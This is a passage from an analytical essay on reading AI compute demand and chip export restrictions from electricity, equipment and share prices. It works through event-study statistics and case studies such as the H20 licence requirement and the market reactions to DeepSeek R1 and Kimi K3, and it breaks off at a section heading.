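The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil and liquefied gas exports from the Persian Gulf. Such a disruption raises world fuel prices, and electricity prices wherever gas or oil plants set them, even if demand for AI has not changed.

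American gas prices are partly protected from price rises abroad. Exports normally link American prices to foreign ones, but Watten and colleagues note that the blockade pushed exports to the limit of American export capacity. Once the terminals were full, further price rises abroad no longer carried over to the United States. On 8 September, gas for October delivery traded at about $2.89 per million British thermal units (a unit of heat), according to ENGIE Resources' *PJM Market update* (2026). PJM's energy cost showed no visible spike in March, the first full month of the war. It was half its February level, though the end of winter explains much of that fall.

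Oil is less protected. It contributed $4.08 per MWh to PJM's average energy price in the first half of 2026, up from $2.44 a year earlier, although the January storm could also explain part of the increase.

The war also weakened an argument for ignoring data centres' effect on the gas price. Watten and colleagues estimate that power plants burned about 2% of American gas to supply data centres in 2024. They expected this to have little effect on the price because American gas was part of a world market, and the amount burned was only about 0.4% of the world total. (They print 0.04%, but their figures give 0.4%.) Once exports reach their limit, the price depends more on the American market. Ramachandran's gas elasticities imply that a 1% increase in demand in a closed market raises the price by about 5% in the short run.

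An analyst can remove much of the effect of fuel by subtracting the cost of a power plant's gas from the price of power. At 8 million British thermal units (Btu) per MWh, the rate Monitoring Analytics uses in its analysis of the storm, gas at $2.89 per million Btu costs about $23 per MWh. ENGIE Resources reported that PJM power for the busier hours of 2027 traded at about $84 per MWh on the same day, about $61 more than the gas cost. The comparison is rough, since the two contracts cover different dates and gas can cost far more in a cold snap. But the gap is too large for the gas price to explain, and it suggests that traders expected power to remain scarce, probably in part because of data centres.

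### Retail rates

Watten and colleagues find that data centres modestly lowered average retail electricity rates in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states would be unreliable, because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. The economists instead use the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947 as an instrument, since fibre-optic cables often run along those highways and data centres locate near the cables. They assume that, after adjusting for population and GDP, the 1947 plan affects electricity prices only through data centres.

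Their main estimate is that 10% more data-centre capacity in a state lowered residential rates by about 0.4% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.2%). The effect was about half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because the instrument is fairly weak in the main estimate and ordinary regression within states gives an effect of only 0.03%. States with long highways also tend to be large, which could affect the cost of power in ways that population and GDP do not capture.

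Data centres raise electricity rates if each MWh they buy adds more to a utility's costs than its existing average cost per MWh, and lower them if it adds less. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $900 million and sells 10 million MWh, each of which costs $40 to generate. Its average cost is $130 per MWh. Data centres then buy another 1 million MWh and require $50 million of new equipment. If generation still costs $40 per MWh, the average falls to about $126, because the fixed costs are spread over more sales. But if the new demand raises the utility's cost of power to $50 for every MWh it sells, the average rises to about $136.

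A modelling study from November 2026 illustrates the second case. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) place 371 announced projects, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, at their reported locations in a model of the Texas grid. The model then finds the cheapest combination of power plants, storage and lines to build. With 2023 weather, households pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour between May and October. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of this increase and new transmission lines for the rest. The increase falls to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants beside the data centres. With weather from other years, the 1.64-cent increase becomes 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

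Texas has no capacity auction, so scarcity appears in energy prices, which the model caps at $5,000 per MWh. But the wholesale price is a poor measure of how much computing capacity companies have built. It adds 0.67 cents to household costs with a quarter of the announced demand, 0.76 cents with three-quarters and 1.12 cents with all of it. An analyst who saw an increase of about 0.7 cents could hardly tell whether it came from 10 gigawatts of data centres or 29, because the model's grid expands to meet the demand.

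The price is also a poor guide to where the data centres are. When the model's grid can expand freely, adding 5 gigawatts of data centres at any of six test locations raises the average wholesale price by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh. Without expansion, the same addition leaves more than 500 times as much demand unmet at Childress, in the north of the state, as at Houston.

The market monitor, Watten and colleagues, and the Texas model can all be right because they cover different prices under different conditions. The retail data end in 2024, five months before PJM's first high capacity price took effect. Data centres added 21.3 gigawatts nationwide in those ten years, while the Texas scenario adds nearly twice as much in one state by 2030. The retail study also compares states with one another, so it can easily miss a cost that neighbouring states share through a single capacity auction. Watten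 and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if equipment runs short or if utilities build for demand that never arrives.

Wholesale price changes also take time to reach households. PJM held its 2025/26 capacity auction in July 2024, and customers began paying the new price in June 2025. Lahvis and colleagues report that average bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices. Bills can take longer to respond in states where utilities own their power plants, because regulators have to approve new rates. By the time data centres clearly affect retail rates, an analyst could usually have learned about them from the capacity auction, building permits or the utility's own forecast.

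### Gas turbines, transformers and copper

Power equipment prices reflect plans further into the future. Watten and colleagues note that a backlog of orders for gas turbines is driving up their price, and cite waiting times of up to seven years. When factories are sold out that far ahead, the waiting time is probably a better measure of demand than the price. But utilities around the world also buy turbines to replace coal plants and meet other growth in electricity demand, and some buyers may reserve turbines for projects that never go ahead.

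Expensive turbines discourage new power plants, which keeps capacity scarce and its price high. An analyst who treats turbine and capacity prices as independent evidence of AI demand will therefore partly count the same thing twice.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also in short supply. Every large data centre needs them, but so do solar farms, factories and utilities replacing old equipment. Higher transformer prices alone are therefore weak evidence of a compute build-out.

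Copper prices are even weaker evidence, because data centres use only a small part of the world's copper supply. If they used 2% and their demand grew by half, total demand would rise by 1%. That would raise the price by about 3.5%, given Ramachandran's estimates of copper elasticities. Ordinary changes in construction, manufacturing or mining can easily hide a change of that size.

Trade policy has moved the American copper price much further. On 8 July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on copper imports, and copper futures in New York rose by about 13% that day. Traders had already been shipping extra metal to the United States in case of a tariff. At the end of the month the administration exempted refined copper, which the futures contract covers, and the price fell by about a fifth. Neither movement was related to data centres. Comparing New York and London prices would have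 shown this, because an American tariff opens a gap between them, while higher demand from data centres should raise both.

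## Share prices around chip export restrictions

Share prices respond to news within minutes, so they are better suited to studying a dated event than to measuring gradual growth. When the United States restricts sales to China, investors mark down companies that lose customers and may mark up companies that could replace them. Economists measure such reactions with an event study, the method Struby used on Lithium Corporation. The method works well when results are averaged over many restrictions, but it is much weaker for chip controls, where an analyst usually has one restriction and a few companies to study.

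### How an event study works

1. Choose the event date, called day 0. This is the first trading day on which investors could act on the news, which may be well before a rule takes legal effect. If a company discloses a restriction after the market closes, day 0 is the next trading day.

2. Estimate how the share normally behaves, using a period that ends before the event. The simplest model is:

   R_it = α_i + β_i R_mt + ε_it

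R_it is the return on share i on day t, and R_mt is the market's return that day. Beta (β_i) is the percentage the share typically moves when the market moves 1%. Alpha (α_i) is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and ε_it is the part of the return the model doesn't explain.

3. Subtract the predicted return from the actual one to get the abnormal return:

   AR_it = R_it − (α_i + β_i R_mt)

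4. Add up the abnormal returns over the event window, from day t1 to day t2. The total is the cumulative abnormal return:

   CAR_i = AR_i,t1 + … + AR_i,t2

5. Compare the total with ordinary variation. If σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns and the window has L days, the test statistic is:

   z = CAR_i / (σ √L)

If abnormal returns are independent and normally distributed, z falls below −1.96 or above 1.96 by chance 5% of the time.

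Suppose a share with a beta of 1.5 and no drift falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%. The model predicts a fall of 3%, so the abnormal return is −2%. If σ is 2.5%, z is −0.8, which is ordinary for a single day.

Longer windows catch slower reactions but also add noise. Over 21 days, the standard deviation of the total is 2.5% × √21, or about 11.5%, so a single share would have to lose more than 22% beyond the model's prediction to pass the test. Averaging over 250 unrelated events reduces the standard deviation to about 0.7%.

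However, the abnormal returns of companies that react to the same announcement tend to be correlated. With N companies whose abnormal returns have a correlation of ρ, the average has a standard deviation of √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N) times that of one company. For ten companies and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 0.61, almost twice the 0.32 for independent companies. Kovács and Szunomár (2026), in *A technológiai háború nyertesei és vesztesei*, studied chip companies' shares around five steps in the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories. After correcting for this correlation, they found a significant reaction to only two of the five steps.

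The test is least trustworthy for one company on one day, because real share returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, and there is no averaging to smooth them out. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* (Gelbach, Helland and Klick, 2013) found that the test is poor at avoiding false alarms and at detecting real effects. The paper's alternative ranks the event day against the share's own earlier abnormal returns, so a fall is significant at the 5% level only if it is worse than about 95% of them. *Single-firm inference in event studies via the permutation test* (Nguyen and Wolf, 2023) proposes a test that also does not assume a normal distribution. A permutation test reshuffles the days many times and counts how often a random selection looks as extreme as the event window. Neither approach helps much if the event comes in a turbulent month and the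 comparison days come from a calm one.

### American suppliers of listed Chinese companies

The best evidence on export controls comes from *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of many separate restrictions. It examines American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its lists. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on the Entity List, the most important of these, and BIS usually refuses. The study also covers a list of military users and the milder Unverified List, which is for companies whose use of American goods BIS could not check.

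They found the suppliers in a commercial database of business relationships. Their sample has 250 events involving 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. They estimated normal returns using data from 150 to 50 days before each announcement, then tracked the shares from 10 days before it to 20 days after. Their models adjust for the market's return and for differences in performance between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. A second version adds profitability and investment.

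Suppliers lost an average of 2.5% in the 20 days after the announcement, mostly in the first few days. The average loss in market value was $857 million. The paper multiplies this by the 156 suppliers to get a total of $130 billion. Multiplying by the 250 events instead would give $214 billion, so the total is only a rough estimate.

The 2.5% loss probably includes a fear of further restrictions as well as the sales lost to the listed customer. It seems large for one customer, since Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of the average affected supplier's customers, and the suppliers also retreated from the rest of the Chinese market. They ended more relationships with Chinese companies that BIS had not listed, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Their revenue fell by 8.6% relative to similar exporters.

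The estimated share-price effect may also include the effect of unrelated bad news about China. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, less than a week after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and both events fall inside the study's window. Companies that sell a lot to China could have fallen because of the tariffs, and none of the factors in the share-price models measures exposure to China. The events are spread over 13 years, which reduces this problem but does not remove it if BIS tends to list companies when relations are already getting worse.

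*Collateral Damage*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly presents the 2.5% as the reaction to the October 2022 chip rules. The figure is an average over all 250 events, most of them unrelated to those rules. CSIS also reports that the PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 8% after the October 2022 rules and 3% after the October 2023 update. These are raw falls, with no normal return subtracted. In October 2022 investors were also reacting to a sales warning from AMD and to a strong US jobs report, which made higher interest rates more likely.

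### Chinese companies that gain

In a preliminary paper, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found that when BIS lists a Chinese company, its American suppliers' shares fall and its Chinese suppliers' shares rise. They think investors expect the Chinese suppliers to replace the American ones. Their poster, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, gives cumulative abnormal returns of −2.93% for the American suppliers and +3.48% for the Chinese ones, from 10 days before the announcement to 10 days after. The American figure is close to the New York Fed's, but the two studies use different windows and probably cover many of the same events.

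Opposite movements are better evidence of a restriction than a general fall because most other bad news affects both groups in the same direction. Let c be a change in worldwide demand for chips, and let r be 1 if there is a restriction and 0 if there is not. If both groups respond equally to demand, their returns are:

American suppliers: c − 2.93r

Chinese suppliers: c + 3.48r

Subtracting the first from the second removes c and leaves 6.41r. If demand fears lower all chip shares by 4% in the same weeks as a restriction, American suppliers' shares fall 6.9% and Chinese suppliers' shares fall 0.5%. The gap between them still points to the restriction. An analyst should therefore compare the two groups rather than require Chinese suppliers' shares to rise.

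*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that being placed on the Entity List reduces a Chinese company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%. Losses that large should have a large effect on a company's share price, but analysts often have no share price to examine because most of these companies are not publicly traded. Of the 670 Chinese organisations in Liu and colleagues' data, only 46 had shares listed in mainland China. Huawei, Nvidia's most important Chinese rival, is not publicly traded either, so analysts have to use smaller competitors such as Cambricon.

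American and Chinese chip companies' share prices did not move in opposite directions in October 2022. In the week after BIS announced its rules, at least 13 chip companies listed in China lost more than 10% of their value and five lost more than 20%, according to TechNode's *Chinese semiconductor firms bear heavy fallout of US chip sanction* (2022). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted that the losers included Naura and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, which make chip-manufacturing tools and might have been expected to gain from the exclusion of their American competitors. But the rules stopped the supply of equipment and parts as well as finished chips. A Chinese toolmaker may depend on foreign parts, and its customers may cancel a whole factory if they can't get American machines that no Chinese company makes. Share prices are more likely to move in opposite directions when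 a restriction covers a finished product that has a local substitute.

Chinese shares also need a longer window. Mainland exchanges stop a share from moving more than 10% in a day, or 20% on the boards where many chip companies trade, so a large reaction can take several days. The Chinese market also closes before the American one opens, so an announcement in Washington affects Chinese prices on the next trading day.

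Nvidia's shares should fall and Cambricon's should rise whether the US restricts chip exports or Beijing orders a stop to buying Nvidia's chips. As with the fall in NAND prices, these opposite moves are therefore not enough to tell which government acted.

### 16 April 2025

On the evening of 15 April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China and expected related charges of about $5.5 billion. The next day its shares fell 6.9%. Shares in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips, fell 7.1% in American trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Curbs and ASML Warning Spur Global Tech-Stock Rout* (2025), after it reported weaker orders than investors had expected. Investors had also been worrying about tariffs all month, and the American government had just opened an investigation that could lead to tariffs on chips.

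The estimate of the restriction's share of the 6.9% depends on what the analyst subtracts. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 2.2% that day, and the PHLX chip index fell about 4.1%. The table uses round numbers for beta and leaves out alpha, which is tiny over one day.

| Benchmark | Predicted return for Nvidia | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −6.9% |
| S&P 500, beta of 1 | −2.2% | −4.7% |
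| S&P 500, beta of 2 | −4.4% | −2.5% |
| Chip index, beta of 1 | −4.1% | −2.8% |
| Chip index without Nvidia, AMD and ASML, beta of 1 | −3.4% | −3.5% |

The last row assumes that Nvidia, AMD and ASML made up a fifth of the chip index and fell 7% on average, which implies that the rest of the index fell about 3.4%. AMD is grouped with Nvidia because the new licence requirement also covered one of AMD's chips, and ASML is separated from the rest because it had its own bad news.

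Including affected companies in the benchmark makes the estimated effect too small. If these companies make up a proportion w of the index and every beta is 1, a restriction that lowers their shares also lowers the index by w times the effect. Subtracting the index then leaves only 1 − w of the effect. Here w is 0.2, so the estimate misses a fifth of it. The remaining companies may also be an imperfect comparison, since some supply parts for the H20 or sell other chips to China that investors now considered at risk.

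A market benchmark, by contrast, should exaggerate the effect of the H20 restriction, because the abnormal return then includes reactions to other chip-industry news, such as ASML's orders and the threat of chip tariffs. In principle, the true effect lies between the market figure and the chip-index figure. But with a beta of 2, the market benchmark gives −2.5%, a smaller drop than the −2.8% from the full chip index, which is the reverse of the expected order. The uncertainty about beta is larger than the difference between the two benchmarks.

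None of the adjusted figures would be statistically significant at the 5% level if σ is 2.5% against the market and 2% against the chip index, which follows Nvidia more closely. But the restriction was real, and Nvidia had estimated part of its cost as a $5.5 billion charge, only about 0.2% of the company's market value of roughly $2.7 trillion. An abnormal return of −2.5% would be a loss of about $68 billion, and −4.7% about $127 billion, so if either is right, investors were mainly pricing in lost future sales.

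Errors in beta matter more in a volatile month, because the resulting error in the abnormal return equals the error in beta multiplied by the market's movement. If the analyst's beta is wrong by 0.5, the abnormal return for 16 April is wrong by 1.1 percentage points. On 9 April, when the S&P 500 rose 9.5% because Trump had paused most of his new tariffs, the same beta would produce an error of almost 5 points.

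*Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that this can create an effect where there is none. The paper reexamines a well-known study of financial companies with connections to Timothy Geithner, whose nomination as Treasury Secretary became public during the 2008 financial crisis. The original study found that these connections were worth a lot to the companies. The effect disappears when the paper compares the companies with a synthetic control, a portfolio of unconnected companies weighted so that its returns closely matched theirs before the event. The same method might improve the estimate for Nvidia, but it would need a set of shares that behave like Nvidia's and have no exposure to Chinese chip sales.

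### 17 July 2024

In an interview published on Tuesday 16 July 2024, Trump, then a presidential candidate, said Taiwan should pay the United States for its defence. Soon afterwards, reports appeared that the Biden administration was considering using the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with even small amounts of American technology. The administration had told allies it was likely to use the rule unless Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own restrictions on China.

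*Nvidia shares tumble over 6% amid geopolitical fears in chip sector* (McKenna, 2024) gives the price changes as of Wednesday afternoon. The last two columns show what one would expect from each piece of news alone.

| Company | Change | Taiwan less secure | Tighter controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | −12% | Moderate fall | Large fall |
| Tokyo Electron | −11% | Moderate fall | Large fall |
| TSMC | over −7% | Large fall | Moderate fall |
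| Nvidia | over −6% | Fall | Fall |
| GlobalFoundries | almost +7% | Rise | Little change |

ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, fell more than TSMC, whose most important factories are in Taiwan. Worry about Taiwan's security alone does not easily explain this. The threatened rule directly targeted both toolmakers, and China was buying about half of ASML's machines at the time. But GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes older types of chip, rose even though it had little to gain from restrictions on Dutch and Japanese tools. Worry about Taiwan explains that rise much better, because customers who are nervous about Taiwan may want factories elsewhere.

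Both pieces of news probably mattered. The pattern does not show how much of Nvidia's fall came from each, because a fall is the expected response to either. ASML's share price is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the company published quarterly results that same morning.

These comparisons were still more informative than those of April 2025. An index would have shown only that chip shares fell in July 2024, whereas individual companies differ in their exposure to Taiwan and to Chinese sales. With more companies, an analyst could estimate each one's exposure to both and regress the day's returns on these estimates. But such regressions show patterns on most days (see the section on scanning below).

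### Leaks and partial anticipation

Investors learned on 17 July 2024 that a new rule was more likely, but none took effect that day. If a rule would reduce a company's value by 30% and news raises the rule's probability by 20 percentage points, the share price should fall by 6%. It may fall again when the government issues the rule.

More generally, suppose that a restriction would change a share's value by V, and that investors already think it has a probability of p. The price then includes pV, and the announcement moves it only by:

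announcement return = (1 − p) V

If V is −5% and p is 60%, the share price falls by about 2% on the day the government announces the restriction. It has already fallen by the other 3%, perhaps over months of rumours. If the government drops the plan instead, the price rises by 3%. The price can also rise when a restriction is announced, if the rule is milder than investors feared.

A share price move around a policy event may have another cause. Kovács and Szunomár found a significant negative reaction to the signing of the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022, although the law gave chip companies money. Congress had passed the bill in late July, so p was close to 1 and investors learned little from the signing. The fall more likely came from warnings of weak sales, which Nvidia issued on 8 August and the memory maker Micron on 9 August. The other significant reaction, a positive one, came on 19 July,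 when Senate leaders announced a quicker way to pass the bill.

Some people learn about a restriction before the public does. According to Nvidia's filing, the government told the company about the H20 licence requirement on 9 April 2025, six days before the disclosure. News reports on 9 April suggested that the administration had dropped the idea. If informed investors had been selling, Nvidia's shares should have risen less than their usual relation to the market predicts. They rose about 17% between the close on 8 April and the close on 15 April, while the S&P 500 rose about 8%. A beta of 2 predicts almost exactly that rise, but with a beta of 1.5, Nvidia did about 4 points better than predicted. Because the result depends on the beta, the comparison could miss a small leak.

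The New York Fed study finds little sign of early trading on average. In the ten days before a listing, the suppliers' cumulative abnormal return was −0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5% to 0.3%. Leaked news could therefore still have lowered prices by 1% on average. In the simpler of the two models, the first significant fall comes the day before the announcement.

Early price movements can also come from a faulty model. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that the apparent rise in shares before the announcement that they will join the S&P 500 disappeared after allowing for other influences on the companies' returns. Some researchers had taken that rise as a sign that traders buy the shares in advance. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu also point out that every event study must assume a date before which the event had no effect. If news of a restriction leaks before that date, it distorts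 the estimate of normal returns, which is one reason to end the estimation period well before the event.

Someone trying to detect a secret restriction, as Alchian detected the secret fuel, is looking for a leak, and a slow leak is much harder to see than an announcement. If σ is 2.5%, a share that loses 2.5% in one day has a z of −1, but one that loses the same amount gradually over 20 days has a z of only about −0.2, because the noise from all 20 days accumulates.

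### Scanning for unannounced restrictions

An event study measures how prices moved around a known date. The reverse approach starts from an unusual price movement and tries to infer whether a restriction caused it. Suppose an analyst follows 10 chip companies over a year of 250 trading days and flags any abnormal fall so large that only 5% of ordinary days produce one. That gives 2,500 chances for a false alarm, so the analyst should expect about 125 a year. If the companies' abnormal returns are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on about 40% of days. If they are correlated, the false alarms will cluster on fewer days, and the analyst could mistake several falls on the same day for confirmation of a restriction.

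Real events are rare by comparison. The 156 suppliers in the New York Fed's sample had 250 events in 13 years, or about one per supplier every 2,000 trading days. At that rate, ten companies would have about 1.2 events a year. This may be too high for a typical company, because every supplier in the sample had at least one event. It may also be too low for 2026, because BIS now uses its lists more. Albertson and colleagues count more than 1,300 Chinese companies added to the Entity List since 2013.

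Most of these events would not set off the alarm. With a σ of 2.5%, the threshold is a fall of about 4.1%. If a restriction lowers a share by 2.5% in one day, the total fall, including ordinary noise, exceeds the threshold about 26% of the time. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 26/5, or about 5, and the prior odds are about 1 to 2,000, so the posterior odds are roughly 1 to 390. The analyst would catch a real restriction about once every three years and see about 375 false alarms over that time.

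With a stricter threshold, the test would raise few false alarms but would also miss nearly all real restrictions. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5% requires a significance threshold of 0.002% for each test, which corresponds to an abnormal fall of more than 10%. The test would then detect a restriction with an effect of 2.5% in about one in a thousand cases.

Looking for patterns across companies, such as days when those with large Chinese sales fell more than others, produces more false alarms than the usual tests suggest. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) tested similar relationships on ordinary days. In 2019, the relation between a company's investment and its share return was significant at the 5% level on 49% of trading days. This happens because companies with similar characteristics react alike to all kinds of news, while the standard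 test treats each company as independent evidence.

Cohn and colleagues recommend comparing the pattern on the event day with the same pattern on many earlier days. They use 199 earlier periods and count the event as significant only if its pattern is extreme by comparison. None of their three examples from 2019, which also included a Brexit vote and a preliminary trade deal between the United States and China, passed this test even at the 10% level. They also describe a version that gives more weight to companies whose returns are less closely related. This version often detected nearly twice as many real effects of a given size.

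Requiring opposite signs also makes a scan more reliable. An analyst could pair each of the 10 companies with a Chinese competitor, and flag a day only if the company's abnormal return is among its lowest 5% and the competitor's is among its highest 5%. If the two returns are independent, this happens by chance on 0.25% of days, which reduces the false alarms from 125 a year to about 6. With effects of −2.5% and +3.48%, and again assuming that each occurs within one day, about a tenth of real restrictions would set off the alarm. The likelihood ratio is then about 40. The posterior odds are about 1 to 50, which is much better than 1 to 390 but means that an alarm would still usually be false.

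The odds improve most when evidence other than share prices narrows the search. If a customs delay or a rumour points to a particular week, the analyst has only 50 company-days to check instead of 2,500, and should expect two or three false alarms from the single-share test. The prior odds are also much higher, because the analyst has a reason to suspect that week.

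## Share prices as forecasts of compute demand

A share is a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, so a chipmaker's share price depends partly on how much compute investors expect companies to buy. Analysts can try to infer that forecast from the price. But the shares can fall while every AI data centre is full, if investors come to expect weaker demand in 2030, lower profit margins or higher interest rates.

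### What a share price includes

Suppose a company will earn a profit of D next year, and investors expect the profit to grow by a proportion g every year after that. They require a yearly return of r, called the discount rate, which depends on interest rates and on how risky the company seems. The value of the shares is then:

P = D / (r − g)

If the discount rate r is 10% and the annual profit growth rate g is 5%, the shares are worth 20 times next year's profit, and only 21% of that value comes from the first five years. The price falls by about 17% if g drops to 4%, if r rises to 11%, or if investors expect every year's profit to be 17% lower. None of these changes affects the number of chips running today, and r can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

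Changes in margins can push share prices and compute in opposite directions. Nvidia reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. If competition forced it to sell the same chips at the same cost for 10% less, its operating profit would fall by 15%. Customers would probably install more chips at the lower price, so compute would grow faster while Nvidia's shares fell.

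Some news affects only one company. Nvidia's shares fell more than 7% on the morning of 12 November 2026 after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned (Manfredi, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Plunges Over 7% as CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*). Technology shares quickly rebounded (AFP, 2026, *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia*). Five days later, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*).

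### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Comparing many companies helps to separate these causes. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, does this for two Chinese AI models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best American models of their time, and both were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them.

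DeepSeek's R1 appeared to have a much larger cost advantage over American models than Kimi K3 did. DeepSeek charged about a 27th of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview, the comparable American model. It put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for leading American models ranged from $79 million to $192 million. Investors reacted to DeepSeek's figures at the time, though other analysts later doubted them. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 for xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5.

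| Share or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| PHLX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

The two releases had similar effects on the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq, but very different effects on individual companies. The heaviest losses in January 2025 were among companies that supply compute, while those in July 2026 were among Chinese AI developers that compete directly with Moonshot. One of these competitors, Zhipu, had made the best open-weight model before K3.

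### Demand for compute or competition between models

If investors learn that AI needs less compute per task, they may expect lower sales for chipmakers and the companies that power data centres. If they learn only that another developer can match the best models at similar prices, they should expect its rivals to lose customers, but total demand for compute need not change.

Power producers' share prices help distinguish fears of competition from fears of lower compute demand, because these companies do not sell AI models. On 27 January 2025, Vistra's shares fell more than 28%, Talen's 21.6% and Constellation's nearly 21%, according to Good (2025) of S&P Global. Competition from DeepSeek could not hurt these companies directly, but they would lose sales if data centres bought less electricity, which analysts at the investment banks Evercore and Jefferies said investors feared.

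Vistra fell further than Nvidia. Companies like Vistra sell much of their electricity at market prices, and a small cut in expected demand can greatly reduce those prices. Their shares had also risen steeply on hopes of demand from data centres, including about 20% in January alone. Entergy, a utility that planned to build gas plants for a Meta data centre, fell only 4.5%. Regulators set most of its rates, so its profits depend less on market prices.

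The share prices of companies that use AI provide another check. In a preliminary paper, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) measured abnormal returns from the release of R1 until 28 January. American companies that had discussed generative AI in earlier calls with investors gained 1.2% relative to those that had not, while AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%. This pattern fits a belief that AI would become cheaper. If investors had instead decided that AI was less useful than they had thought, its users should have lost value too.

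Taboga concludes that K3 was mainly news about competition. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but earn most of their money elsewhere, fell by only about 1%. Nvidia fell less than the chip index in July, whereas in January it had fallen nearly twice as much as the index. Nvidia gets most of its revenue from data centres, so a lower forecast of compute demand should have hurt it more than the average chipmaker.

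Fears about compute demand probably still played some part, since the chip index fell almost four times as much as the S&P 500. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says investors worried that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive computing power. Other investors thought competition between AI developers would increase spending on infrastructure, which lifted shares in SMIC, China's largest foundry, by as much as 5.4% on 20 July, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

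### Why the returns do not measure the models' effects

Taboga does not treat the returns in the table as effects of the two models. They are raw price changes, not abnormal returns, and other news arrived on the same days. Both releases came during earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the table does not give an upper limit on the models' effects.

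The choice of dates is also a problem. The window in the table opens four days after R1's release. Taboga chose it because market commentary linked the fall on 27 January to DeepSeek, so the size of the fall influenced the choice. An event study of the release day alone would have missed most of the reaction. The two windows also differ in length. Returns run from the close on the first date to the close on the last, so the first window covers one trading day and the second covers two.

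The choice of end date can greatly change the measured loss, as it does for Zhipu. Its shares fell 28.5% on 17 July and another 19.6% on 20 July, the next trading day, according to 快科技's *智谱暴跌 Kimi只是导火索* (2026). Extending the window to 20 July increases the loss from 35% to about 48%. The article's title describes Kimi as only the trigger, so other worries about Zhipu may account for part of the fall.

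### What happened to compute demand after January 2025

Demand for AI chips did not decline after R1. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data-centre products alone, nearly as much as in the whole financial year that ended in January 2025. Higher chip prices may explain part of the growth, but they would also indicate strong demand.

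People also used AI much more. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many AI models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a week when R1 was released and 58 trillion a week in July 2026. Closed models from the four largest American developers fell from 64% of this traffic to 23%, but their traffic still grew almost 40-fold. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers can switch models unusually easily, so these shares may not represent the whole market.

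Taboga explains the growth with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of demand for AI work. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for each task, compute is the only cost, and the price of compute does not change. With an elasticity of 0.5, people request 41% more work, so total compute use falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they request 183% more work, and compute use rises by 41%. Investors in January 2025 therefore had to estimate this elasticity as well as DeepSeek's efficiency. Evercore's analysts pointed out the same day that cheaper AI might spread faster and keep demand for power high.

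The later growth contradicts the fear that efficient models would shrink the market for chips, but it does not prove that the fall in share prices was a mistake. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value on 27 January but remained worth roughly $2.9 trillion, so investors must still have expected very large profits. They had lowered a high forecast. Nobody can observe how much compute companies would have bought if DeepSeek had never released R1, and new uses, such as AI agents that work through long tasks, also raised demand in the following year.

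### Inferring expected spending from many companies

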